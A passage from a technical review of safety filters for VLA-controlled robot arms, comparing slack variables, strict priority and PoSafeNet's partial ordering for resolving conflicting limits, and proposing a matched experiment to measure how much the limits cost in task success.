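No value of u satisfies both limits, but the software still has to send the motors a command. Agarwal's filter passes on the VLA's command unchanged, which removes the protection when it matters most. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, which is better, but the gap to the hand then closes at 0.40 m/s.

A common remedy is *slack*, which lets the filter exceed a limit at a penalty:

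minimize ½·(u − u_policy)² + w_glass·s_glass² + w_hand·s_hand²,

subject to u ≤ 0.10 + s_glass and u ≥ 0.30 − s_hand

Here the two values of s are the amounts by which the command exceeds each limit. If both weights are large and equal, the arm moves at 0.20 m/s and exceeds each limit by 0.10 m/s. If w_hand is nine times w_glass, it moves at 0.28 m/s. Another option is *strict priority*, under which the filter satisfies the limit for the hand first and respects the limit for the glass only as far as that allows:

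| Remedy | Speed towards the glass | Glass limit exceeded by | Hand limit exceeded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 0 m/s | 0 | 0.30 m/s |
| Slack, equal weights | 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Slack, hand weighted nine times as much | 0.28 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| Strict priority for the hand | 0.30 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0 |

Slack therefore brings back the trade-off that hard constraints were supposed to avoid. WBAG uses a single slack variable, with a weight of 10,000, for all its limits, so it relaxes every limit by the same amount. In this example, it would give the glass as much protection as the hand. But with such a large weight, the trade-off matters only when limits conflict. If the glass were the only concern and the policy commanded an approach at 0.40 m/s, the arm would exceed the limit by less than a tenth of a millimetre per second.

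Strict priority needs no weights, but it can sacrifice a lot on a lower-ranked goal for a tiny gain on a higher one. The arm would have to knock over the glass to keep the hand 10 centimetres away instead of 9.9. This is reasonable if the higher limit prevents an injury, but not if it only keeps a comfortable distance. A designer who uses strict priority should therefore rank the injury limit above the glass and the comfort distance below it.

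Ranking every limit can also be arbitrary. If two similar glasses are on the table, there may be no reason to rank one above the other. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) uses a *partial ordering*, in which the designer ranks only the pairs with a clear priority. The software applies the limits one after another, changing the command just enough to satisfy each. It applies higher priorities later so that they can override lower ones. In the example, a stationary arm already satisfies the limit for the glass, and the limit for the hand then changes the arm's speed to 0.30 m/s. In the reverse order, the arm would end up at 0.10 m/s. For limits with no ranking between them, a neural network learns from demonstrations which order to use or how to blend the results.

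Wong and colleagues tested PoSafeNet on a simulated two-link arm, ranking joint limits above obstacle avoidance. PoSafeNet satisfied both constraints throughout. BarrierNet, a comparison method that imposes all limits at once, exceeded the joint limits when run without slack. Adding slack kept the arm within those limits, but it entered the forbidden area around the obstacle.

In another test, a wheeled robot had to pass three obstacles of equal rank. Without slack, the comparison methods had a solution at every step in only 35–78% of runs, whereas PoSafeNet always produced a command. One of the methods with slack also avoided every obstacle, but it finished further from the goal. The partial ordering did well in these tests, but they don't prove it is always better than slack.

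The proof behind PoSafeNet assumes that satisfying one unranked limit never breaks another. If the arm can avoid one glass only by hitting another, and the designer hasn't ranked them, which one it hits depends on a trade-off the network learned in training. That is probably fine for two similar glasses, but the same trade-off would determine which person gets hit if the arm could avoid one person's hand only by hitting another's.

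Applying limits in sequence can also break a lower-priority one unnecessarily. Suppose the arm can back away as well as move left, and the limit for the hand requires the two speeds to add up to at least 0.30 m/s. For a stationary arm, the smallest change in command that meets this limit is 0.15 m/s in each direction, which exceeds the glass's limit of 0.10 m/s on leftward speed. But moving left at 0.10 m/s and back at 0.20 m/s would satisfy both limits. The filter should first look for a command that satisfies every limit, and use the priorities only if there is none.

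### A matched test of what limits cost

The published results can't show whether a filter lowers task success more than a learned trade-off does, because they come from different robots and tasks. For example, SafeVLA's success rate rose under a constraint, but it controlled a wheeled robot in simulated homes, while most of the filters here were tested with π0.5 on tabletop tasks. The comparisons also use VLAs that weren't trained to avoid obstacles, so they show what a filter adds to such a policy but not whether it would outperform one trained to avoid them.

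A fair test would compare three versions of one VLA: one trained with tuned weights, one trained with a budget and a multiplier, and the original with a filter added. It would also include the original alone and the tuned version with the filter, since the two methods may work best together. Every version would get the same cameras and development time, and would run on the same arm with the same arrangements of objects.

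The arrangements should include clear tables, where any delay is wasted time, and tables with a glass close to the mug, moving objects, and objects that come into view late. To test conflicts between limits, the researchers could have a padded dummy hand approach from one side while a glass stands on the other. They should record completed tasks, the total time including any backing out, and damage to every object on the table, not only to one chosen obstacle.

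Agarwal's simulations are a good model for the analysis. Every method started from the same positions with the same random numbers, and Agarwal decided in advance to count two methods as equivalent if their rates differed by less than 3 percentage points, allowing for uncertainty. With unrelated scenes, detecting a drop in completions from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 runs per version. Matched scenes would reduce that to about 150 if two versions had different outcomes in a fifth of the scenes. Five versions would then need 750 runs, or 25 hours on a real arm at two minutes per run.

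The researchers should then repeat the test in simulation with exact positions for every object. If the filtered version performs worse than the tuned one only when it relies on cameras, the remedy is better perception. If it performs worse even with exact positions, the limits themselves or the way the filter enforces them are causing the loss, and looser margins or better planning might reduce it. If it completes as many tasks as the tuned version on cluttered tables and is hardly slower on clear ones, the argument that limits reduce performance too much would no longer apply to tasks like fetching a mug.
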